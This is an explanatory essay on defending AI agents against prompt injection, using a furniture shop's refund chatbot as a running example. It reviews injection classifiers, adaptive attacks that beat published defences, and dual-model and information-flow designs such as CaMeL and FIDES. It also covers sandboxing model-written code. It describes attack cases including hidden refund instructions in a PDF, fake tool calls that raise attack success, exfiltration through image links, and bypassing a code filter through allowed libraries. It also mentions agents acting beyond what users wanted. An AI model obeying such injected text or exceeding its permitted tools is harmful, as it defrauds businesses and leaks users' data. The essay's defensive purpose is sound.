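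The thresholds apply to probabilities, but a classifier's score isn't one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained the same classifier five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold for its score ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. To learn how likely a request that scores 0.8 is to be hostile, the shop would have to check how many of its own requests with that score were hostile. It would have to check many requests, because a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten attacks.

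### How well classifiers work

The 90% and 1% in the example are plausible for some classifiers on some data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers that screen text for injected instructions. With its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, one of them, PIGuard, caught 95% of the attacks in a collection of emails, tables and code, but 2% of those in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that handle things like calendars and bank accounts. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from the first collection.

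False positives varied just as widely. One test, fairly close to the furniture shop, imitated customer service at a retailer and an airline. In that test, the classifiers flagged between 0% and 93% of the harmless tool results at their default settings. Many of these results contained nothing like an instruction. In AgentDojo, PIGuard gave its highest risk score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

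The best classifier in the customer-service test, from Horizon-Labs, caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate. Its training data resembled the text that agents handle, but it caught only 38% of the attacks in the emails, tables and code. The shop might well find a suitable classifier, but it would have to test candidates on its own order records and attachments.

Harmless requests about security are particularly hard to classify. A classifier that did almost perfectly on Shire and Kim's standard test data flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they took from public sources. They chose these prompts to be hard, so the rate in ordinary traffic would be lower. But a customer might send a similar request, for example by pasting in a suspicious email and asking whether the shop sent it.

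All these tests used fixed attacks, but a real attacker can try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the defences were classifiers, and the attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

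The automated attacks on the classifiers received the classifier's score after each attempt, which gave them an advantage over a customer of the shop, who would see only the reply. But people in a competition run by the same researchers also broke every defence, some with only limited feedback. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary business instructions, so a classifier could not have caught them without flagging many more harmless requests. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

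In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier in auto mode, a working product, blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and missed about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent went further than the user wanted. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, and it doesn't cover attacks. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, which is closer to the shop's problem.

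Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic strengthened the classifier after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the classifier's effect, because attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the same models without auto mode. The testers had also developed their attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

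### Checking twice

A two-stage classifier screens everything with a quick check and sends only the doubtful cases to a slower one. Auto mode works this way. Its first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. After the second stage rechecked the flagged actions, the false positive rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%.

This tradeoff is usually worthwhile when attacks are rare. If the shop's classifier had these error rates, sandboxing everything the quick stage flagged would cost almost four times as much as sandboxing only what the second stage confirmed, because even a small cost per customer adds up across 85,000 honest customers.

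The largest published example guards Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that reads the model's internal activity and adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, this stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness. An earlier version had also held up against paid testers, but experts outside that programme eventually broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

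Cunningham and colleagues explain that the first stage can tolerate more false positives because it passes requests on rather than refusing them. The same reasoning supports sandboxing suspicious requests. Anthropic also applies this reasoning in auto mode, where a blocked action doesn't end the session and the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

A second stage can save computation without making a classifier more accurate. *CT0* (2026) describes a system that runs a slower check only on requests with a middling score, about a third of the total. It caught 94.4% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the harmless ones. Running the slower check on every request caught slightly more harmful requests at a similar false-positive rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a larger model handles requests that score between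 two thresholds. The shop's thresholds for sandboxing and refusal also define a middle range, but a request in that range gets a restricted answer instead of a second check.

### When the text can't settle it

Even a perfect classifier would leave some requests in doubt. If a hundred people send exactly the same message and one of them is hostile, each message has a 1% chance of being an attack, and nothing in the text can show which one it is. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*.

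They also asked 95 people whether a model should answer seven requests of this kind. When someone who wanted to protect her personal information asked how scammers obtain it, 57% leaned towards answering and 15% towards refusing. For a question about how hackers had broken into a website in the news, 23% favoured answering, 35% favoured refusing, and the rest were unsure. Two-thirds would have refused to explain how someone made a bomb in a school laboratory. The survey did not measure how many of the people who ask such questions are dangerous.

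Xu and colleagues also built a filter that recognised their own method of disguising harmful requests, and it blocked most requests disguised that way. They didn't measure how many legitimate requests it would block, so the filter may have succeeded partly by refusing those too.

If the text of a request doesn't show whether to sandbox it, where it came from or the sender's record may help, though Xu and colleagues note that the benefit of such context is still untested. Otherwise, the application has to choose a response it can give to everyone who sends that message. If the answer itself would be dangerous, the application could give a general explanation without the harmful details, or a reply from a fallback model, which OpenAI and Anthropic use for some flagged traffic.

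### Does a sandbox still need a good classifier?

A sandbox is useful for a wide range of classifiers, between those good enough that the shop could just refuse the attacks and those so bad that the attacks would reach the full handler anyway. The shop's classifier flags hostile requests at 90 times the rate of harmless ones. With the illustrative costs and 0.1% of requests hostile, a shop without a sandbox needs a ratio of about 100 before refusing flagged requests is worthwhile, while sandboxing them is worthwhile from a ratio of about 10.5.

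Refusal becomes better than sandboxing only when the share of attacks a classifier catches is about 1,800 times the share of harmless requests it flags. A classifier that caught 90% of attacks could flag no more than 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic's weapons classifiers flag about that share of all traffic, so simple refusal may be the right choice for a narrow and very dangerous subject. Most of the classifiers Liu tested on tool results fall far short of this ratio.

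The other half of the objection is stronger. If attackers learned to evade the shop's classifier nine times out of ten, most of their requests would never reach the sandbox. Sandboxing the flagged requests would then cost 100,490, slightly more than having no classifier.

A provenance rule is more useful against such attackers. Suppose 50,000 of the million requests include an attachment, and all the attacks are among them. Sandboxing every request with an attachment would cost 54,000, no matter how cleverly the attackers wrote. Relying on the classifier would cost less than half as much if it caught 90% of attacks, but more if it caught fewer than about 59%.

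Attackers who are customers could respond by typing their instructions into the message. The shop could therefore withhold the refund tool whenever a request contains an outside file, whatever its classifier score, and use the classifier and the sender's record to judge typed messages. Some attacks would still reach the full handler, so its refund tool needs limits too.

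## How can a model read hostile text without gaining authority?

Some part of the shop's system has to read the carpenter's estimate to find out what the repair costs. The shop can't be sure the model will ignore the white paragraph, so it should assume the model will obey it and limit what that model call can access.

### What to withhold

| Withhold from the model call | Attack this prevents |
|---|---|
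| Secrets in the developer's instructions, such as the largest refund that needs no approval | The attacker gets the model to repeat its instructions, then claims just under the limit |
| Other customers' data | The model copies the list of recent buyers into its reply |
| Earlier conversation | The model reveals the address and phone number that the customer gave ten minutes ago |
| Tools | The model issues the refund or sends the email itself |
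| Credentials | The model reveals the payment service's password, and the attacker uses it directly |
| Write access to memory | The model saves a note that this customer's refunds are pre-approved, and the full handler reads it next week |
| Output that the application renders or executes | The model writes an image link that leaks data, or harmful code that the application runs |

Training a model to resist attacks doesn't replace removing tools it doesn't need. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagined a smart home whose owner asks an assistant to read her guests' messages, one of which demands that the assistant open the front door. The attack remained practical against a model trained to ignore injected commands. An assistant without the door tool could have read the message safely.

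Data can also leak when the model uses the right tools. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that loads credentials while debugging a program and then includes them in a report the user requested for a teammate. In another example, one user's private budget reaches a different user through the agent's memory.

Displaying a model's reply can leak data, a risk that is easy to overlook because the reply looks harmless. Many chat windows display images from web addresses that the model supplies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked model can put private data in such an address. The customer's browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears, which sends the data to the attacker's server without a click. They also mention data hidden in non-printing characters. The sandboxed handler should therefore show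 plain text, remove invisible characters, and include only links that the shop's own code inserts. If the application runs code from the model, it also needs to isolate that code from the operating system.

### Why a label isn't enough

It would take less work to keep the full handler and mark the estimate as untrusted in the prompt. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, system messages rank above user messages, and tool results have no authority. A developer might therefore present hostile text as the result of a tool call that never happened.

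In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, expected mock tool calls to help. They tested seven models as judges on three tasks: marking maths answers right or wrong, scoring a chatbot's reply from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two replies. The attacker had to find a single piece of text that, submitted in place of a real answer, would get a favourable verdict on many different questions.

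Another model wrote the attacks, revising each text over seven rounds based on how often it worked on 20 questions. Gros and Gleave ran this search 18 times for each combination of model, task and prompt layout, then tested the best attack from each search on 60 new questions.

In 60 comparisons between prompts with and without the fake tool call, the attacks clearly worked better with it in 29 and worse in one. The other 30 showed no clear difference. On the maths task, attacks succeeded more often with the fake tool call in 17 of 21 comparisons. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the attack success rate from 57% to 91%. A written warning not to trust the answer cut the rate for GPT-5.4 to 2%, but adding the fake tool call raised it to 63%.

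Many of the maths attacks claimed that the answer had already been verified. Gros and Gleave suspect that such a claim is more convincing in a tool result because models learn in training that tools usually return the truth. Their results also fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models represent text more by how it sounds than by how it is labelled.

The experiment covered judging tasks, fixed attacks and the models' default settings. When Gros and Gleave replayed the maths attacks against GPT-5.4-mini with more reasoning, attacks using the fake tool call succeeded 27% of the time, down from 97%. Better training might eventually make the label reliable. For now, a white paragraph that reads "refund pre-approved by head office" might be more persuasive as a tool result than as part of a customer's message. The label also doesn't remove anything in the table above, so a model that misreads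 the label can still issue the refund.

### Two models and an orchestrator

In April 2023, Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model plans actions and uses tools but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs both models and passes results between them.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a summary of the estimate to the claims team. The design works as follows.

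1. The privileged model asks for a summary of the PDF.
2. The orchestrator gives the PDF to the quarantined model and stores its answer under the name `SUMMARY`.
3. The orchestrator tells the privileged model that `SUMMARY` exists, but not what it contains.
4. The privileged model asks to send `SUMMARY` to the claims team.
5. The orchestrator inserts the text and sends the message.

The white paragraph can corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the model that chose the recipient never read it.

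Passing text by reference works when the plan doesn't depend on what the text contains. But the next step in handling the customer's complaint depends on what went wrong. In that case, the quarantined model can return a typed result, a set of values in a fixed format that code can check. The customer's message is also untrusted, so the quarantined model reads both it and the PDF, while the privileged model works from the shop's standing instructions.

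For the wardrobe, the quarantined model might return a six-digit order number, a category (damaged, late, wrong item or other), and a repair cost. Code rejects anything else and checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The privileged model receives "204518, damaged, £40" and requests a refund. The refund tool's code enforces the shop's rule by paying only the original card, capping the refund at the order's price, and sending any claim above £50 to an employee.

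The white paragraph's request for a different card fails because the result has no field for a card number. Its request for a list of recent buyers fails because neither the quarantined model nor the refund tool can get one. The paragraph can still cause the quarantined model to report a repair cost of £600, but an employee would then review the claim. The privileged model decides so little here that a few lines of ordinary code could replace it.

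### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the dual-model design among six patterns for limiting what hostile text can do.

| Pattern | What it permits | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions | The model reading the results | Trigger the wrong action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results fill in the details of a plan | New steps after the model has read anything untrusted | Change the details, such as the text of an email |
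| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns, say, a number | One document affecting how the model reads another | Get a false result for his own document |
| Dual model | The privileged model handles untrusted text by reference | The privileged model reading that text | Corrupt the text behind the reference |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Untrusted text changing the program | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
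| Context minimisation | The user's message determines a lookup | The message influencing the final reply | Cause the wrong lookup |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation for a furniture retailer's chatbot. In a similar case, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The application turns his message into a database query and then deletes the message, so the model that writes the quote never sees his argument.

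Plan-then-execute wouldn't stop this customer, because the plan would follow his request. It can also fail against hostile documents if the plan includes powerful tools. For example, if an assistant commits to using only the commands that find and move files, a hostile file can still make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

A shop that accepts attachments needs protection against both the customer's message and the attached file, and the paper recommends combining patterns. It assesses the patterns by reasoning through ten applications and does not measure how many attacks they stop or how many tasks they block.

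### CaMeL

A sample plan in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) helps to show a gap in the dual-model design. In the plan, an assistant reads the messages in a channel, has a quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends a note to that address. If an attacker posts a false address for Bob, the attacker gets the note, even though the privileged model planned every step correctly and never saw the post.

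Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. If an employee asked for a refund of the repair cost on order 204518, the program might look like this.

```
order    = look_up_order("204518")
estimate = read_attachment(order)
cost     = ask_quarantined("What is the repair cost?", estimate, Amount)
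issue_refund(order.card, cost)
```

A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. At the third line, it gives the estimate to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `cost`. The white paragraph can change that value, but it can't add a fifth line to the program.

The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. It labels `cost` and anything calculated from it as coming from an attachment, and `order.card` as coming from the shop's records.

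Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function written by the developer. The function receives the tool's name, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The shop's policy might require the card number to come from the shop's own records, and allow a refund amount taken from an attachment only if it is £50 or less. If the program had taken a card number from the PDF, the policy would block the refund. These labels work without any model having to understand them, unlike a label in a prompt.

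Two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation of CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that in one, the user had told the assistant to follow the instructions in a document, which included making a payment. CaMeL's designers had placed such cases out of scope. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

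*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports new runs of CaMeL. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one group succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. Separating the two models is therefore not enough protection on its own. In one task, the user asked the assistant to read a file and follow it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, which gave the file control of the tools again.

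*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a related system, DRIFT, with several newer models, and attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. Without a defence, one of these attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash about half the time.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction comparatively modest, while *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) says that systems of this kind complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks. The reduction probably depends on the model and on how strict the policies are. CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only filter or rephrase the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the model has to write a whole program.

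### Losing authority by reading

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan before any tool has returned a result and can't revise the plan afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the model plan one step at a time. The model may read untrusted text, but after doing so it can't take certain actions.

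Each piece of data in FIDES has a label for integrity, either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and a set of permitted readers. When the system combines two pieces of data, it also combines their labels:

$$T \sqcup U = U, \qquad \{A,B,C\} \sqcup \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}.$$

When two pieces of data are combined, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. The conversation has a label too. One policy permits consequential actions, such as refunds, only while the conversation is trusted. Another allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

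In the simplest version, which Costa and colleagues used for comparison, the conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the estimate enters it, and the refund tool stops working. This enforces in code the advice David C relayed that a model's privileges should drop while it processes someone else's text. But the assistant then can't give refunds to honest customers either.

FIDES delays reading untrusted results by keeping them in variables, which the model can pass to tools unread. The model can also have a quarantined model answer a question about a variable, with the answer restricted to a type such as yes or no. A policy might allow a refund after a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an instruction, but not after free text. If the model needs more than a restricted answer, it can open the variable, but it then loses access to the consequential tools.

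Costa and colleagues tested these designs with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each design completed when there was no attack, and an average that weights the four settings equally.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Loses authority on reading untrusted text | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
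| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

After Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and none against either protected design. When FIDES ran with its policies off, 21 attacks succeeded. The protection lowered the share of tasks completed by about 34 percentage points, slightly more than Kolluri and colleagues report. A stronger model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and on average it beat the simpler protected design by 16 points instead of 8.

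The perfect score against attacks is partly due to how the test was set up. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a shop has no list of which fields in its own data attacks will use. They also left out the restricted answer types, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them, so the experiment didn't test the feature that would help most with the wardrobe complaint.

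Some of the lost tasks can't be recovered by a better model. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A system that makes a payment based on a legitimate file will also make one based on a malicious file, unless something outside the file distinguishes them.

### Later systems

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with an ordinary agent are unfair, because real products often ask the user before doing anything consequential. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES. It gives the model the policies so that the model can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily, and it lets the model ask a person to endorse a document. If an email lists ten errands, the person approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

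PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. These measurements included no attacks and assumed that a person would approve every action needed for a successful task. Endorsement would be risky for the carpenter's estimate, because an employee who opened the PDF would see an ordinary price and endorse the white paragraph along with it. The system would have to show her the extracted text.

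CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a CaMeL program against a developer's rules before the program runs. A rule could require, for example, that an employee approve every refund before it takes place. CaMeLoT examines every path through the program, and if one breaks a rule, it describes that path so that the model can write a better program. It sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies how loops behave.

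Ji and colleagues take a coarser approach in SEAgent, which labels whole tools, databases and agents and controls how information moves between them. They report that no attack succeeded on their benchmarks and that SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* claims nearly as good results for its own system, RANDORI. These results are promising, but the systems' designers obtained them on simulated tasks, not in live products.

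### A false complaint can still earn a refund

None of these systems can verify whether the wardrobe door is cracked. The quarantined model reports what it reads, so hostile text can distort the report without containing any commands.

Qu and colleagues call resistance to this kind of distortion "judgment integrity". If $q$ is the user's request, $d$ the document and $J$ the model's decision, they require that

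$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

for any added text $\delta$ that shouldn't affect the right answer. A model that reviews research papers would fail this test if it gave a paper a higher mark because the paper called itself the best in its field. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but none against biased judgement, because a biased review doesn't require a forbidden tool call. In the shop, a sad story in the estimate might persuade the quarantined model to classify ordinary wear as damage.

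Even a model that met this condition would pass on a plausible lie. If the estimate lists £40 for repairing an undamaged door, an impartial model will report £40, and the application will pay it under the refund rule. A human clerk given the same document might do the same.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that searches files for invoices. At worst, a hostile file can be counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by supplying an actual invoice. A similarly sensible target for the shop is that hidden text should gain an attacker no more than an ordinary false claim would. The shop can then use retailers' existing fraud checks, such as asking for a photograph or collecting the damaged part. It should also cap the total it refunds automatically each day, because the £50 limit applies to each claim and someone with a hundred accounts could still collect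 £5,000.

Hidden text can hurt an honest customer too, for example by making the quarantined model report a repair cost of zero. The shop can reduce this risk by showing her the order number, category and amount and letting her correct them before she submits the claim. Her corrections would still have to pass the refund rule.

### Is the guarantee worth the lost usefulness?

The main advantage of these designs is that their protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text or how often he tries. Even if a white paragraph completely controls the quarantined model, it can't name a new card. Nasr and colleagues showed that classifiers can't offer this kind of protection.

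The guarantee depends on correct labels and policies, though, and CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the tools do nothing beyond their stated function. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-on skills for agents, in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. CaMeL and FIDES also treat the user's own request as trusted, which a public support desk can't do.

The shop would probably lose less than the benchmarks suggest, because its customers' requests are more predictable than AgentDojo's tasks. But if a customer wants the door replaced with one from a display model and delivered to her sister, her request won't fit the fields, and she will have to wait for an employee.

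In the earlier comparison, typed results reduce $l$, the harm an attack can do in the sandbox, but raise $c$, the burden on an honest customer. That tradeoff is worthwhile for requests that could lead to a refund, but not for questions about opening hours, where an attacker has little to gain and a free-text answer from a model without tools would be more useful.

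## How are commands and code written by a model contained?

CaMeL and similar systems control which tools a model can call and with what values. That helps less when a tool runs programs written by the model, because a program can do anything the computer running it permits. The shop's calculation tool runs such programs. If a customer who bought a wardrobe, a lamp and two bedside tables at 15% off asked what her refund would be for returning one table, the model would write a few lines of Python to calculate it. If a hidden paragraph hijacked the model, the model could instead write a program that reads the shop's stored passwords or deletes its order records.

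### Why filtering the code fails

One defence is to check each program before running it and reject anything dangerous. PandasAI, a library that answers questions about data by having a model write Python, had such checks. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, got past them. The checks allowed certain well-known libraries. Those libraries had loaded others, including one that can run any command on the computer, so a hostile program could use the allowed libraries to reach forbidden functions.

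An outside researcher publicly reported a problem with the filter in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a fix that July, and in November NVIDIA showed them ways around it. The maintainers also added an option to run the code in a container and a model that checks whether code is safe, though NVIDIA expects attackers to get past that model too.

A more careful filter might have lasted longer, but it would still have to predict a program's behavior from its text. Filtering commands by name is no easier because, as Wang and Zheng point out, hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or include its own version of it.

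A permitted command can also start other programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a command before running it, but can't see or control the processes the command starts. The operating system can, because every process has to go through it to open a file or use the network. A rule enforced by the operating system therefore applies to the whole program, however the model wrote the code.

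A sandbox has to cover every route by which an agent can reach a tool. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, an agent that runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox with access to little besides its workspace. IronClaw sandboxes only the tools it calls directly, not those it reaches through a separate server.

### What the code shares with its host

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls files, memory and the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the code inside can reach. This matters because hostile code could use a bug in the kernel to escape.

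The lightest sandboxes are ordinary processes with fewer permissions. On a Mac, Seatbelt applies a written policy to a process. Linux has several tools that developers often combine. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, containing only the folders it needs. Landlock lets a program give up access to files and network ports without help from an administrator. Seccomp filters system calls, which are requests to the operating system, as Janus did in the 1990s. Any processes that the code starts inherit these limits, but every sandboxed process still uses the host's kernel.

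A container has its own files, list of processes and network connections, so the software inside runs as if it had a computer to itself. The container too uses the host's kernel. Most of its protection depends on how the developer sets it up, and a container with access to the host's private folders protects very little.

gVisor adds a second kernel of sorts, an ordinary program that handles most of a container's system calls itself. An attacker would first have to find a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

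A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the host, so an attacker who takes over the inner kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices to reach the host. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built Firecracker to make virtual machines small enough for short jobs. Firecracker leaves out most of the usual virtual devices, which also leaves fewer places for an attacker to find a flaw. Its memory overhead is less than 5 MiB per machine.

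The table combines start-up times from Wang and Zheng with other costs from their tests and from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Start-up | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap | No measurable slowdown of a database under Sandlock |
| Docker container | The kernel | About 300 ms | The same database ran at about 76% of normal speed |
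| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, reached through gVisor | About 200 ms | Almost none for pure calculation, but 10–200 times slower when code opens and closes many files |
| Firecracker virtual machine | The hypervisor and hardware | About 100 ms | High, in Anthropic's rating |

Wang and Zheng say they timed only Sandlock and Docker on their own machine, so the other start-up figures are rougher. Their figure for Firecracker is consistent with AWS's promise that it starts in less than 125 ms on a particular type of server. Wang and Zheng developed Sandlock, which relies on process restrictions, but they recommend a small virtual machine for services that run hostile code from many customers. Anthropic rates gVisor and virtual machines equally highly if the developer sets them up correctly.

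These differences are often smaller than the time it takes to load the code's libraries. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container that needed three large Python libraries and had none of its files on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the libraries. With the files already on disk and compiled, importing a single library still took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a copy of a process's memory saved after the import, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

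They tested 50 snapshots and found that the restore time in seconds was roughly

$$T = 0.32 + 0.0031\,S,$$

where $S$ is the size of the snapshot in megabytes. A 32 MB snapshot, enough for four common data libraries, therefore takes about 0.42 seconds. Readie clones a new container from a snapshot for each program and destroys it afterwards, so one user's data doesn't remain in memory for the next.

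Choosing snapshots is hard for a general agent. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new libraries after its first step. The shop's calculations need only Python's built-in libraries, so the shop can prepare one small snapshot before any customer's data enters it.

### Files, network, credentials and limits

Even a virtual machine offers little protection if the developer puts the shop's passwords inside it and connects it to the internet. The sandbox also needs rules about what goes in and out.

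In Anthropic's sample container setup, the code runs as an ordinary user and can read the project folder but not change it. It can write only to temporary folders, which disappear when the container stops. The container has 2 GB of memory, two processors, no network and a limit of 100 processes, which prevents a program from freezing the machine by repeatedly copying itself. None of these settings limits how long a program runs, so the application also needs a timer outside the container.

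Read-only access can still expose secrets, because developers often leave passwords and keys in project folders. Copying only the files a task needs into the sandbox is safer than sharing the whole folder and trying to list every file to hide.

Egress control, which limits the traffic leaving a sandbox, usually relies on a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to destinations on an allowlist. The sandbox has no other connection, so a program that ignores the proxy can't reach the internet. The proxy in Anthropic's own sandbox decides by the name of the requested site, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that it doesn't read encrypted traffic. A hostile program can therefore sometimes name a permitted site and reach another one behind it. To prevent that, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires installing a special certificate inside the sandbox. NVIDIA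 also recommends restricting the lookups that turn site names into addresses, since an attacker can hide data in the names.

The proxy can also add credentials, so the code never holds them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this works when Claude Code runs in the cloud and saves its work to GitHub. The proxy checks a limited credential kept in the sandbox and confirms that the work is going to the right branch of the project before attaching the user's real token. Hijacked code could still misuse whatever the proxy permits, but it couldn't steal the token and use it elsewhere.

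Anthropic argues that limits on file access and network access are effective only together. Code with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read, and code that can change any file can alter the system to gain network access.

NVIDIA's team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

1. Block network connections except to known destinations. This prevents the code from sending data out or giving an attacker remote control of the machine.
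2. Block writes outside the agent's workspace. Some files elsewhere, such as those that run whenever the user opens a terminal, would let an attacker's code start again later without the sandbox.
3. Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, so changing them may be the easiest way out.

NVIDIA is strictest about configuration files. A user may approve some other exceptions, but she can't approve a model's edits to these files and must make them herself. NVIDIA also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, using a separate kernel, keeping secrets out of the sandbox, and asking for approval each time an action would break the isolation rules, rather than reusing the first answer.

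It also advises against letting old code and secrets pile up in a long-lived sandbox. Using a new sandbox for each task avoids this, though an agent may lose work it still needs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called DeltaBox that saves only the changes between two states and can return to an earlier one within ten milliseconds. But restoring files doesn't bring back data that has already left the sandbox. Sandlock, for example, can discard changes to files but can't undo requests the code has already sent over the network.

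### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. The containment differs between them mostly because of where the code runs and who supervises it.

In claude.ai, code written by Claude runs on Anthropic's servers in a temporary gVisor container. Each session has its own files, and the code can't reach the user's computer. Like any company that runs strangers' code, Anthropic is mainly concerned with protecting its servers and isolating customers from one another. Claude has no lasting workspace, which limits what it can do.

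Claude Code works on a programmer's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and did so less carefully over time, so Anthropic added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands run inside it can change files in the workspace without the user's approval, but can't use the network unless the user allows it.

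In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure counts interruptions and doesn't show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but stopped the agent partway through a task more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice a problem in time.

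Claude Code's sandbox confines commands, but Claude's file tools and connectors run outside it, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. For unattended work, Anthropic advises putting the entire agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can ask the user to let the command run outside it, unless an administrator has turned that option off. As of May 2026, if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran commands without it by default.

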